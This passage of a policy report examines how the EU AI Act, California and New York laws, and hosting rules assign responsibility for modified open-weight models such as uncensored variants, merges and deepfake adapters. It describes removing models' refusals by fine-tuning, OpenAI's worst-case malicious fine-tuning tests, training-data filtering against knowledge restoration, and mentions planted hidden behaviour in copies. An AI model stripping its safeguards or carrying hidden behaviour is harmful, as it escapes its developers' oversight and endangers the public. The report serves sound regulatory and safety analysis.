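- adjusting the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the seller's own settings page
- replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version

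Whether a change requires a new conformity assessment depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the first one. A provider can reduce later work by describing likely changes broadly at the start. If E's assessment covers only adjustments to the scoring, and D then uploads a better merge, E may need a new assessment before it can switch. E may not need one if it planned for new models and set limits on how far the results may shift.

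A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification, and CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking for this periodically. This would be easier than a similar check on a chain of derivatives, because one identifiable company is responsible for the system and has its records.

### Systems that nobody has assessed

CERRE argues that the concept of a substantial modification does not fit general-purpose systems well, because they usually have no conformity assessment and therefore no assessed purpose against which to compare a change.

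In the paper's clearest case, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool that filters CVs. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether the company becomes the provider if it only gives the chat system to all its employees, and human resources staff start using it to summarise CVs or compare candidates while still ranking them by hand. If a low threshold applied, many employers would become providers of high-risk systems without having decided to build anything. Systems that act on their own may also begin doing high-risk work as part of a broader task that nobody intended for that purpose.

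This reading of the Act is sound, and the problem is greater for open-weight models. A chat system at least has a seller who describes its purpose. D's merge is not a system, has no assessed baseline, and may have no stated purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would require conformity assessment for more general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start, and its provider would need to assess it. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not prevent this if the provider's marketing promoted that use.

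Providers will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. That would keep their systems out of the high-risk category, and could also release them from having to help a company that ignores the exclusion. CERRE points out that suppliers' separate duty to make written agreements has no such waiver, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would free providers from that duty.

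### Guidelines still to come

The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate planned guidelines for each. In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*.

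It appears not to have published either text by late November 2026, even as a draft. The draft on high-risk classification, which was open for comment until 23 July, notes only that guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported a consultation on a different document, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

CERRE recommends that the guidelines on substantial modification include lists of changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. CERRE says fine-tuning on different data and replacing safeguards are among the kinds of change that could affect compliance. Such lists would help E decide when to reassess its tool, but they would not help E find out what B did to the model before E downloaded it.

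### Free, open-source and personal systems

A developer that releases an AI system under a free and open-source licence normally escapes the Act. The exceptions are high-risk systems, systems that the Act prohibits, and systems with transparency duties, which include most chatbots. The Act would still apply to E's recruitment tool if E released it under an open licence, because the tool would still be high-risk.

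Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions have also covered systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. An open licence therefore does not protect the publisher of a free "undressing" application.

A student who publishes a free CV-ranking program as a hobby probably has not placed it on the market, because that requires a commercial activity. But a developer can also become a provider by putting a system into service, which the Act defines as supplying it for first use directly to the user, or for one's own use, with no mention of commerce. The student might therefore become the provider of a high-risk system when an employer downloads the program. It seems more sensible to hold the employer responsible for putting the program into service, but the employer did not develop it and perhaps did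 not put its own name on it. If neither of them is the provider, nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment.

The Act separately exempts private individuals from its duties on users when they use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The exemption covers someone who runs C's quantised copy at home to write stories. If the same person owns a shop and uses that copy to rank job applicants, the exemption no longer applies. The shopkeeper may also have become the system's provider by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The exemption covers only people who use systems, so it does not protect someone who publishes them.

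### How much of the hubs' activity ends in an assessed system

Nobody seems to have measured how many models on Hugging Face or Civitai end up in systems that need a conformity assessment. The hubs count downloads but not the products people build with the models. The EU database of high-risk systems could eventually help, but only if providers had to name the model inside each system.

Probably only a small share of derivatives are intended for the listed high-risk uses, which are in fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. People typically use image-model adapters to add a style or subject, and many publishers of uncensored models intend them for erotic role-play, neither of which is on the list.

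A small share of models could still affect many people, and those models may be very ordinary. The hub's most downloaded model, the small search component all-MiniLM-L6-v2, can also be used as a simple way to match CVs with job advertisements. It could well be part of more high-risk systems than any uncensored variant.

Many small web applications on Hugging Face let visitors chat with a model about anything. Under a literal reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, such an application would be high-risk if its publisher acts commercially and does not exclude high-risk uses. The Commission is unlikely to want a conformity assessment for every demonstration page, but the number of systems that need one could depend heavily on the final wording.

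Even with full compliance, conformity assessment would not cover the modified models that have caused the most concern. Making sexual deepfakes and helping with cybercrime are not on the high-risk list, so tools built for these purposes need no assessment unless they also have a listed use.

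## What the original developer can be made responsible for

Almost no one who publishes a modified model has a provider's duties under the AI Act, and conformity assessment covers only finished systems with a high-risk use. Company A, which trained the base model, is the only company in the chain that is certainly a model provider. However, the Act requires little of A because A's model is open-source and well below the top tier.

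### Why start with the developer

The best argument for putting duties on original developers is that there are few of them. On Hugging Face, 20 organisations trained the base models for about 424,000 derivatives, whereas at least 1,055 accounts have published uncensored models they made themselves. An authority can write to 20 organisations and expect most of them to have lawyers, staff and money. At the chip prices assumed earlier, A spent about $2.7 million on computing to train its model. Fine-tuning it with a thousand times as much computation as the hospital group used would cost about $5,000, so A could easily afford to test what a hostile modifier might turn its model into.

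Original developers also have the most influence before release, when they decide what the model learns and whether to publish its weights. If A keeps detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, B cannot recover that knowledge by removing refusals. C's quantised copy will lack it too, and D's merge will have it only if the second parent did. A loses most of this influence once it releases the weights, because a safer new version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded.

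Opponents of such duties are right that A cannot recall its model after release, but only partly right that it cannot foresee what strangers will do with it. A can expect someone to remove the model's refusals, but it cannot foresee that Company E will rank job applicants with a distant descendant of the model, or that an uploader will plant hidden behaviour in a copy. It would be fair to make A prepare for the predictable changes, but not to make it answer for all of them, since it would then be liable for the actions of people it has never heard of.

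Critics also worry that liability would end open release, since developers can avoid the risk by keeping their weights private. Developers that are hard to sue might then take over the market. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributes the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best models, and says the United States has no open-weight competitor at the same price and quality. The committee wants government support for an American alternative, which gives it a reason to stress the gap, but Chinese models also lead in the download figures.

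If strict liability discouraged only Western developers, more users would turn to models whose developers are harder to hold to account. This is a good reason to prefer pre-release duties with a known cost, such as testing, over open-ended damages afterwards.

### What an open-source release removes

A provider below the top tier that releases its model as free and open source is exempt from the two documentation duties and does not need an EU representative. The European Commission justifies this partly on the grounds that open models contribute to research and growth, and partly on the grounds that they are transparent. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

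The exemption means A does not have to give Company E a document that E needs. According to the European Commission's FAQ, other providers must tell the companies that build on their models what kind of data they used for training and testing, where it came from and how they selected it. A has to publish only the usage information, so E might learn more about the training data from a developer that keeps its weights secret than from A. A must still make a written agreement with E if A counts as E's supplier.

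The original developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because an open licence reveals little about the data. The policy must include a way to identify and respect notices from rights holders who refuse to let others mine their work for data. The scope of the copyright exception that permits such mining is unsettled, and the European Commission (2026) noted in July that a case on it, C-250/25, was still before the Court of Justice. Developers of models released before August 2025 do not have to retrain them if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

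Neither of these remaining duties has much to do with harmful modifications. A training summary might show roughly whether A used a collection of scientific papers, but it would not show how the model behaves after someone removes its refusals.

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges commercial users while giving academics free access, or if it offers the model only on its own website alongside paid advertising. Requiring users' personal data for access also counts as making money from the model, unless the data are used only for the model's security. The developer may still sell optional support.

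If a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider loses the exemption and takes on the top-tier duties. Under Article 55, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these include adversarial testing and reducing any systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use.

The return of the EU representative requirement matters because authorities can deal with the representative instead of a developer in California or Hangzhou. The representative must keep the model's documentation for ten years, and if it has reason to think its client is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office. A foreign developer of a free model below the top tier needs no representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact.

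### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A could use its licence to forbid people from using the model to harm others, but it may then lose the exemption. The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" to mean that anyone may use the model for any purpose, with few conditions beyond crediting the developer and passing on the same terms. It does not count licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, ban redistribution, or require a separate licence above a certain number of users.

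The conflict is narrower than it appears from these rules, because the guidelines also allow specific safety terms. A licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would almost certainly be allowed, and a ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent probably would be too.

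Google's Gemma licence also forbids sexual chatbots, which is harder to defend because erotic fiction between a consenting adult and a machine does not obviously threaten public safety. Meta's Llama licence fails for a different reason. It restricts use by scale, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

Losing the exemption would add little work for Google, which has to document its proprietary models anyway. A developer with ten employees would feel the extra paperwork more, and might choose a standard licence with no safety terms to avoid it. This would reduce public safety only modestly, since licence terms often disappear from derivatives and the operators of many services built on uncensored models already ignore them.

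Still, the rule discourages an easy precaution for little benefit, and the developer has to judge for itself whether a restriction is proportionate. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by publishing a short list of safety clauses it accepts.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board approved it in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

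Only the Code's copyright chapter applies to A. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the transparency chapter leaves out free and open-source models without systemic risk, and the safety chapter covers only systemic-risk models.

The safety chapter sets duties for top-tier developers that bear on modified versions of their models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a written framework for managing systemic risk at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. They must also carry out a full risk assessment before release, continue to monitor the model afterwards, and recognise the importance of cooperating with "downstream modifiers".

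Signatories must also review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. Two of the listed reasons are directly relevant to derivatives. One is a serious incident or near miss involving the signatory's own model "or similar models", which would naturally include an uncensored variant. The other is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective, which anyone who publishes weights can expect within days. A careful signatory would therefore assess the model from the start as if it never refused a request.

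Measure 5.1, later in the chapter, supports the same conclusion. Safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, which explicitly includes fine-tuning attacks, and must suit the way the developer releases the model. No known method of training a model to refuse meets that standard once the weights are public. A signatory with an open-weight model in the top tier could show that the model would be acceptably safe without its refusals, build in stronger protection, or keep the weights private.

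The developer could also delay releasing the weights. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the Code's examples of safeguards include opening access in phases, beginning with registered users of the developer's own interface. This would let the developer see how people use the model before taking the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

The Code's security rules, by contrast, stop applying to a model's weights once the developer has published them, because there is no point in protecting a file from theft if the developer offers it for download.

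### Who has signed

The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had 26 companies, according to Kroet (2025). The undated list on the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page has 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Several signatories release open weights, including Mistral, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs.

Meta refused to sign, claiming the Code restricts innovation. TechInformed noted in 2025 that the list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the Commission's page still lists neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek. Alibaba's absence matters most for derivatives, since new derivatives are most commonly based on its Qwen models.

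A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show in some other way that it meets them. The European Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models after release. Signatories get more trust from the Commission and possibly lower fines, but these benefits matter little to a company that doubts the Commission will ever fine it.

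### Testing a deliberately modified version

A developer can learn a good deal about what modifiers will do by making similar modifications itself before release. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes. The company trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers.

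They then compared the modified gpt-oss with other models. It performed worse than o3, a model OpenAI offered only through its own services, and o3 was itself below the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as "High" risk in either field. The modified gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. The researchers say these findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

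The study is a good template for a legal duty because its result is closer to a worst case than a test of the unmodified model would be. This is because OpenAI's staff had more skill and computing power than almost any uploader. However, OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was acceptable. The test also covered only two kinds of harm, and people may find better ways to improve the model years after its release.

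Comparing a new model with existing open models can miss a gradual increase in danger. If every developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, the total increase could be large without any single release looking irresponsible. A fixed limit, like the "High" level in OpenAI's policy, avoids this, provided the company does not raise it.

EU law may not have required the test. OpenAI reported that training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation in the European Commission's example, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, well under the 10^25 threshold for the top tier. The total under EU law could be higher, because the Commission also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer later discards.

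Outsiders can run similar tests once a model is public, as Anthropic did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but by then people had been downloading the model for weeks. Z.ai could have obtained the same result before release, while it could still act on it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training, and B removed that behaviour. Some researchers have instead tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built an automatic filter that removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some with the filter and some without. Filtering accounted for less than 1 per cent of the training computation.

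The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, lasting more than ten times as long as the best alternative tested. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to make developers responsible for derivatives, but the attack was cheap. By the Commission's formula, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or seven hours on the chip in its example, which costs about $14 at $2 an hour. A well-funded group could afford much more training, but it would first have to collect enough of the right text, which is probably harder than paying for the training.

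The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know where to find that information. It works less well when harmful and ordinary knowledge overlap. For example, a developer could hardly remove everything useful to a hacker and still have a model that writes good software.

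Filtering training data cannot prevent many of the harms seen on the hubs. A model needs no special knowledge to write racist abuse, and the maker of a deepfake adapter supplies the missing knowledge with 20 photographs.

Developers also have commercial reasons to filter lightly. In 2022, Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained that the model drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later. OpenAI removed some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from the training data for gpt-oss, a narrow category that few ordinary users would miss.

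A reasonable rule would require developers to filter their training data only for a few subjects where the knowledge is dangerous, and to do worst-case testing for the rest. Even then, A's filter would not protect users of D's merge if the second parent model came from a developer that had not filtered its data.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers, demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them and require providers to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

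An order to stop offering the weights of a dangerous open-weight model would slow its spread only in the first days after release.

Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, asking some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. An open-weight developer could say little about monitoring, because it cannot see what people do with their copies. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models.

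The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal requests. Open-source developers are not exempt from the copyright and training-summary duties, so open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, may well be among the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. A company that ignores a formal request receives another, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

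Later steps have focused on companies that mainly sell access to hosted models. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. There appears to have been no public action against any developer over modified copies of its model, or against a Chinese developer under these rules.

The AI Office has limited means to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter that Uuk describes warns that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to develop its own ability to verify claims about computing power and test results.

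Open weights make testing easier, because the AI Office can download a model, remove its refusals and test it without asking permission. Checking how much computing power went into training is harder. The formula 6 × *P* × *D* uses the number of parameters, which anyone can count in the file, and the number of training tokens, which the file does not record. A developer could therefore understate the number of tokens and stay out of the top tier. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it, and can act on an alert from its scientific panel.

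The Act also gives companies that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain about its provider, so Company E could report A for failing to publish a training summary. E has no similar right against B, C or D, because they are not providers.

### How American laws treat derivatives

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, which would have made original developers responsible for derivatives, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For a base model just above the threshold, that amount of fine-tuning is about 30 per cent of the original computation, close to the Commission's one third.

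Under the Commission's guidelines, a small modification creates no new provider, and no one is clearly responsible for it. SB 1047 classed the result of such a modification as a "covered model derivative" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, but the final text limited this to copies the developer controlled.

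Opponents argued that this would end open release. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that developers would hold back if they had to answer for other people's misuse. The bill never took effect, so how developers would have responded is unknown. "Reasonable care" is a more forgiving standard than the critics sometimes implied, and a test like OpenAI's would have been good evidence that a developer had met it. Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

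California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops covered derivatives. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. The framework does not have to include tests of modified versions, but a company that promises such tests must carry them out.

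A modifier becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The law requires large developers to describe how they secure their unreleased weights, but this requirement does not restrict open release.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and can be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations.

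| Law | Training compute above which it applies | Who answers for an outsider's small change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for the top tier | Nobody directly, though a top-tier developer has to assess foreseeable risks |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP, if training also cost over $100 million | The original developer |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Nobody directly |
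| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Nobody directly |

Company A trained its model with about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about one-fortieth of the amount needed for any of the American laws to apply. Most models that people can run and modify at home are even smaller.

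## What hosting platforms can be made responsible for

Even when a small modification leaves nobody clearly responsible for a model, the hub that stores the file can delete it within minutes. Hugging Face and Civitai are also companies with staff and funds, unlike many of the people who upload to them. EU law already gives hubs some duties, mostly through its rules for websites that store other people's material rather than through the AI Act.

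### Why a hub is normally not the provider

The European Commission treats the user who uploads a model as its provider, because the hosting platform does not develop the model or market it under its own name.

The AI Act's lesser roles for companies that pass a product along don't fit hosting platforms either. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI *system* available on the EU market. Importers also deal only in systems. A file of weights is a model, so a hub that only stores it has no role under the Act.

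The position is less clear for Spaces, the small web applications on Hugging Face, which AI Forensics numbers at 1.5 million. Each Space combines a model with an interface, which makes it a system, and Hugging Face supplies the computers that run it. Hugging Face might therefore be a distributor. Distributors of high-risk systems must check for the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions, and must hold back a system they have reason to think breaks the rules. Hugging Face could reply that the Space's creator makes it available and that the company only provides the server. The AI Act supports that argument by leaving the EU's existing liability protection for hosts intact, but the argument seems to be untested in court.

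### When a hub does more than store files

Some hubs also run models for paying customers. The Commission counts access through a programming interface or cloud service as placing a model on the market, but only if the model was not already available in the EU. If Company A has already uploaded its model for anyone to download and a hub later sells access to it, Company A remains the provider, because the hub neither developed the model nor was the first to supply it.

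The answer could change if A's licence clearly excludes the EU. A hub that offered EU customers a chat page running A's model would then become the model's provider, as Company E would by selling a tool built on it. A hub that offered only a programming interface probably would not, because an interface alone is arguably not a system.

A hub that runs a model also has the control over its use that A lost by publishing the weights, which is a good reason to expect more of it than of a hub that only stores the model. Its legal protection is also weaker, because EU law protects hosts from liability for information that users provide, and an image that the hub's own machines generate does not clearly qualify.

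If a hub publishes its own quantised copy of A's model, it becomes a modifier like Company C. Quantisation uses almost no computation, so the hub falls far below the one-third threshold and is not the provider. But it cannot claim a host's protection for that file, because no user supplied it. Hugging Face also trains its own models. SmolLM3, released in 2025, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula puts its training compute at 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Hugging Face is therefore probably the provider of SmolLM3.

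A platform may lose its protection from liability for models that it promotes. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses this protection for offers that it actively helps sellers to present or promote. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that automatic indexing and recommendation do not by themselves show that a platform knows about specific illegal uploads. An automatically generated list of trending models looks more like YouTube's recommendations, while a hub whose staff chose an undressing tool for a featured list would be closer to eBay.

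### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), adopted in 2022, is the law that matters most for hubs. Under it, a host is not liable for illegal material that a user uploads if it doesn't know about the material, or if it acts quickly once it does. Authorities may not require hosts to monitor everything they store. A host doesn't lose its protection by voluntarily searching for illegal material.

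Suppose a woman finds that an adapter on a hub reproduces her face and that its page shows nude sample images. The hub must give her an easy way to report it. Her notice should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact address, include her name and email, and state that she is acting in good faith. If a careful host could see from the notice that the material is illegal, without detailed legal analysis, the hub counts as knowing about it and risks liability if it does nothing. The hub must tell her its decision and how she can challenge it.

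The DSA requires a timely decision but sets no deadline. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with new rules in the United States and Britain that require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours.

If the hub removes the adapter, it must send the uploader a statement of reasons that identifies the law or site rule it relied on. The European Commission applies this duty to all hosting services. Online platforms, meaning hosts that make users' material available to the public, must also file these statements in the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, where in principle anyone could see which models a hub has removed and why.

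Online platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions, prioritise notices from approved expert organisations, and suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material. Most of these extra duties do not apply to firms with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover up to €10 million. Hugging Face is too large for that exemption, but Civitai might qualify. Hugging Face appears to accept that it is an online platform. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the hub's rules, reproduces a clause that gives EU users access to out-of-court dispute settlement, which the DSA requires only of platforms.

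The most demanding duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission does not appear to have put any model hub in this category. When the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems took effect, the Commission sent information requests under the DSA to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The list includes no hub, although Stan (2026) had pointed out in July, in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, that many of the tools behind the apps are hosted on Hugging Face.

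National regulators supervise smaller platforms. After AI Forensics published its findings on Spaces in July, France's high commissioner for childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the Commission, to the police reporting service Pharos and to Arcom, the French regulator for online platforms (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission told MLex that it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Neither the referral nor the Commission's examination seems to have led to a public decision.

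### When a file of weights is illegal content

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". This definition is easy to apply to a photograph but harder to apply to a model, which can produce both lawful and unlawful outputs. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) calls this one of the hardest problems in platform governance so far, because an AI system can both contain content and be an open-ended tool.

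Courts disagree about whether weights contain content. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the parameters therefore contained copies of them. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the training images. Both are first-instance rulings, and they concerned different models. If the Munich view prevails, a model that has memorised protected text could be illegal content even if most of its users never ask for that text.

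The case for treating a likeness adapter as illegal is stronger. It exists to reproduce one person's likeness, and its page usually names that person. In its *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025, the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was responsible under data-protection law for a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The marketplace could not rely on a host's immunity to escape that responsibility, and it had to check such advertisements for consent before publishing them. If courts applied this reasoning to hubs, a hub might have to check for consent before publishing an adapter that sexualises a named person. Courts could also distinguish the cases, because an adapter is not itself a picture of anyone or a statement about anyone.

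Company B's uncensored language model is much harder to call illegal. If someone sent the hub a phishing script that the model wrote, this would show that a user had done something illegal, not that the model file was illegal. For comparison, EU criminal law on hacking requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute programs designed or adapted *primarily* for certain computer crimes. A model that answers every question has many other uses, so it would rarely meet this test, but a model fine-tuned to write malicious code and advertised to criminals might. The hub would therefore have to judge the publisher's purpose, and the model card may be better evidence of that than the weights.

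The ban on sexual deepfake systems does not remove this difficulty, because it applies to systems rather than model weights. A Space that generates fake nude images of real people on request can be an illegal product, and the hub can be liable if it ignores a clear notice about it, but the weights behind that Space might remain lawful to host.

### The American 48-hour rule

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required covered platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-made images, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act mainly covers services whose primary purpose is to offer a forum for users' content. Civitai fits that description well because it has large public galleries of generated images. Hugging Face is a less certain fit because most of its users come for models and datasets.

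Either way, the duty applies to images, so a hub would have to remove nude sample images from an adapter's page but could leave the adapter online. Transformer's undated article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes a similar limit in the wider law. Sharing such images was illegal in both the United States and Britain, according to the article, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing tools for making them.

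On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive about those tools, in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. She asked how many Spaces could generate such images, how many the company had removed, and how a victim could report one. She also asked the company to describe the roles of the hub, the Space's operator and the model's developer in preventing misuse. The letter does not oblige Hugging Face to answer, but any law on hubs would need to start from these facts.

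### What the hubs prohibit and what they remove

Hugging Face's rules already go further than most laws. They prohibit sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The hub can suspend accounts and, according to ConductAtlas, has a separate address for copyright complaints. Publishers can "gate" a model, requiring users to request access and share contact details before downloading it. Hugging Face itself has occasionally restricted a model. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that its author had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board.

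Enforcement is weaker than the written policy. Transformer found dozens of models on the hub explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. AI Forensics found tools for digitally undressing people by searching for Spaces tagged as not safe for work, a label Hugging Face can also see. Thousands of uncensored language models remain available, evidently because Hugging Face does not consider a model's failure to refuse requests a violation.

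For its July audit, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. The few that had any moderation checked only their outputs, never the user's prompt or picture. The researchers then gave the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request to make her topless. Seven did so. This shows that a visitor could easily find such a tool, but nine popular editing models are too small and unrepresentative a sample to show that most of Hugging Face's image models would do the same, as *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) implies.

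Most of the demand was for depictions of private individuals. Of 1,081 requests that AI Forensics logged over a week, only 3.6 per cent involved a recognisable person. A hub that blocked a list of celebrities' names would therefore miss nearly all the people these users wanted to depict, although some of the pictures may themselves have been AI-generated.

According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. The technical claim is plausible for the platform as a whole, because each Space is a separate program whose author decides how a request reaches the model, so there is no single place to install a filter.

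Hosting platforms should check their most popular tools. Repeating a one-sentence test on the thousand most used image Spaces every month would take fewer than three researchers. Hugging Face could require the Spaces that fail to add a check, such as the free one that comes with Stable Diffusion, or take them offline. The check would make mistakes and a determined user could copy the code elsewhere, but casual users would lose a free tool that runs on someone else's computer.

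Civitai at first forbade only sexual depictions of real people and allowed other models of them. In May 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors, it banned all content depicting real people. The processors quickly achieved what the site's own rules had not, but nobody can appeal to a card processor under the DSA, and the ban also covered harmless uses such as satire of politicians.

That July, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and other copies may have gone elsewhere, but it suggests that the ban made many of these models harder to find without eliminating them. There seems to be no published measurement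 of how downloads changed.

### Can removal work?

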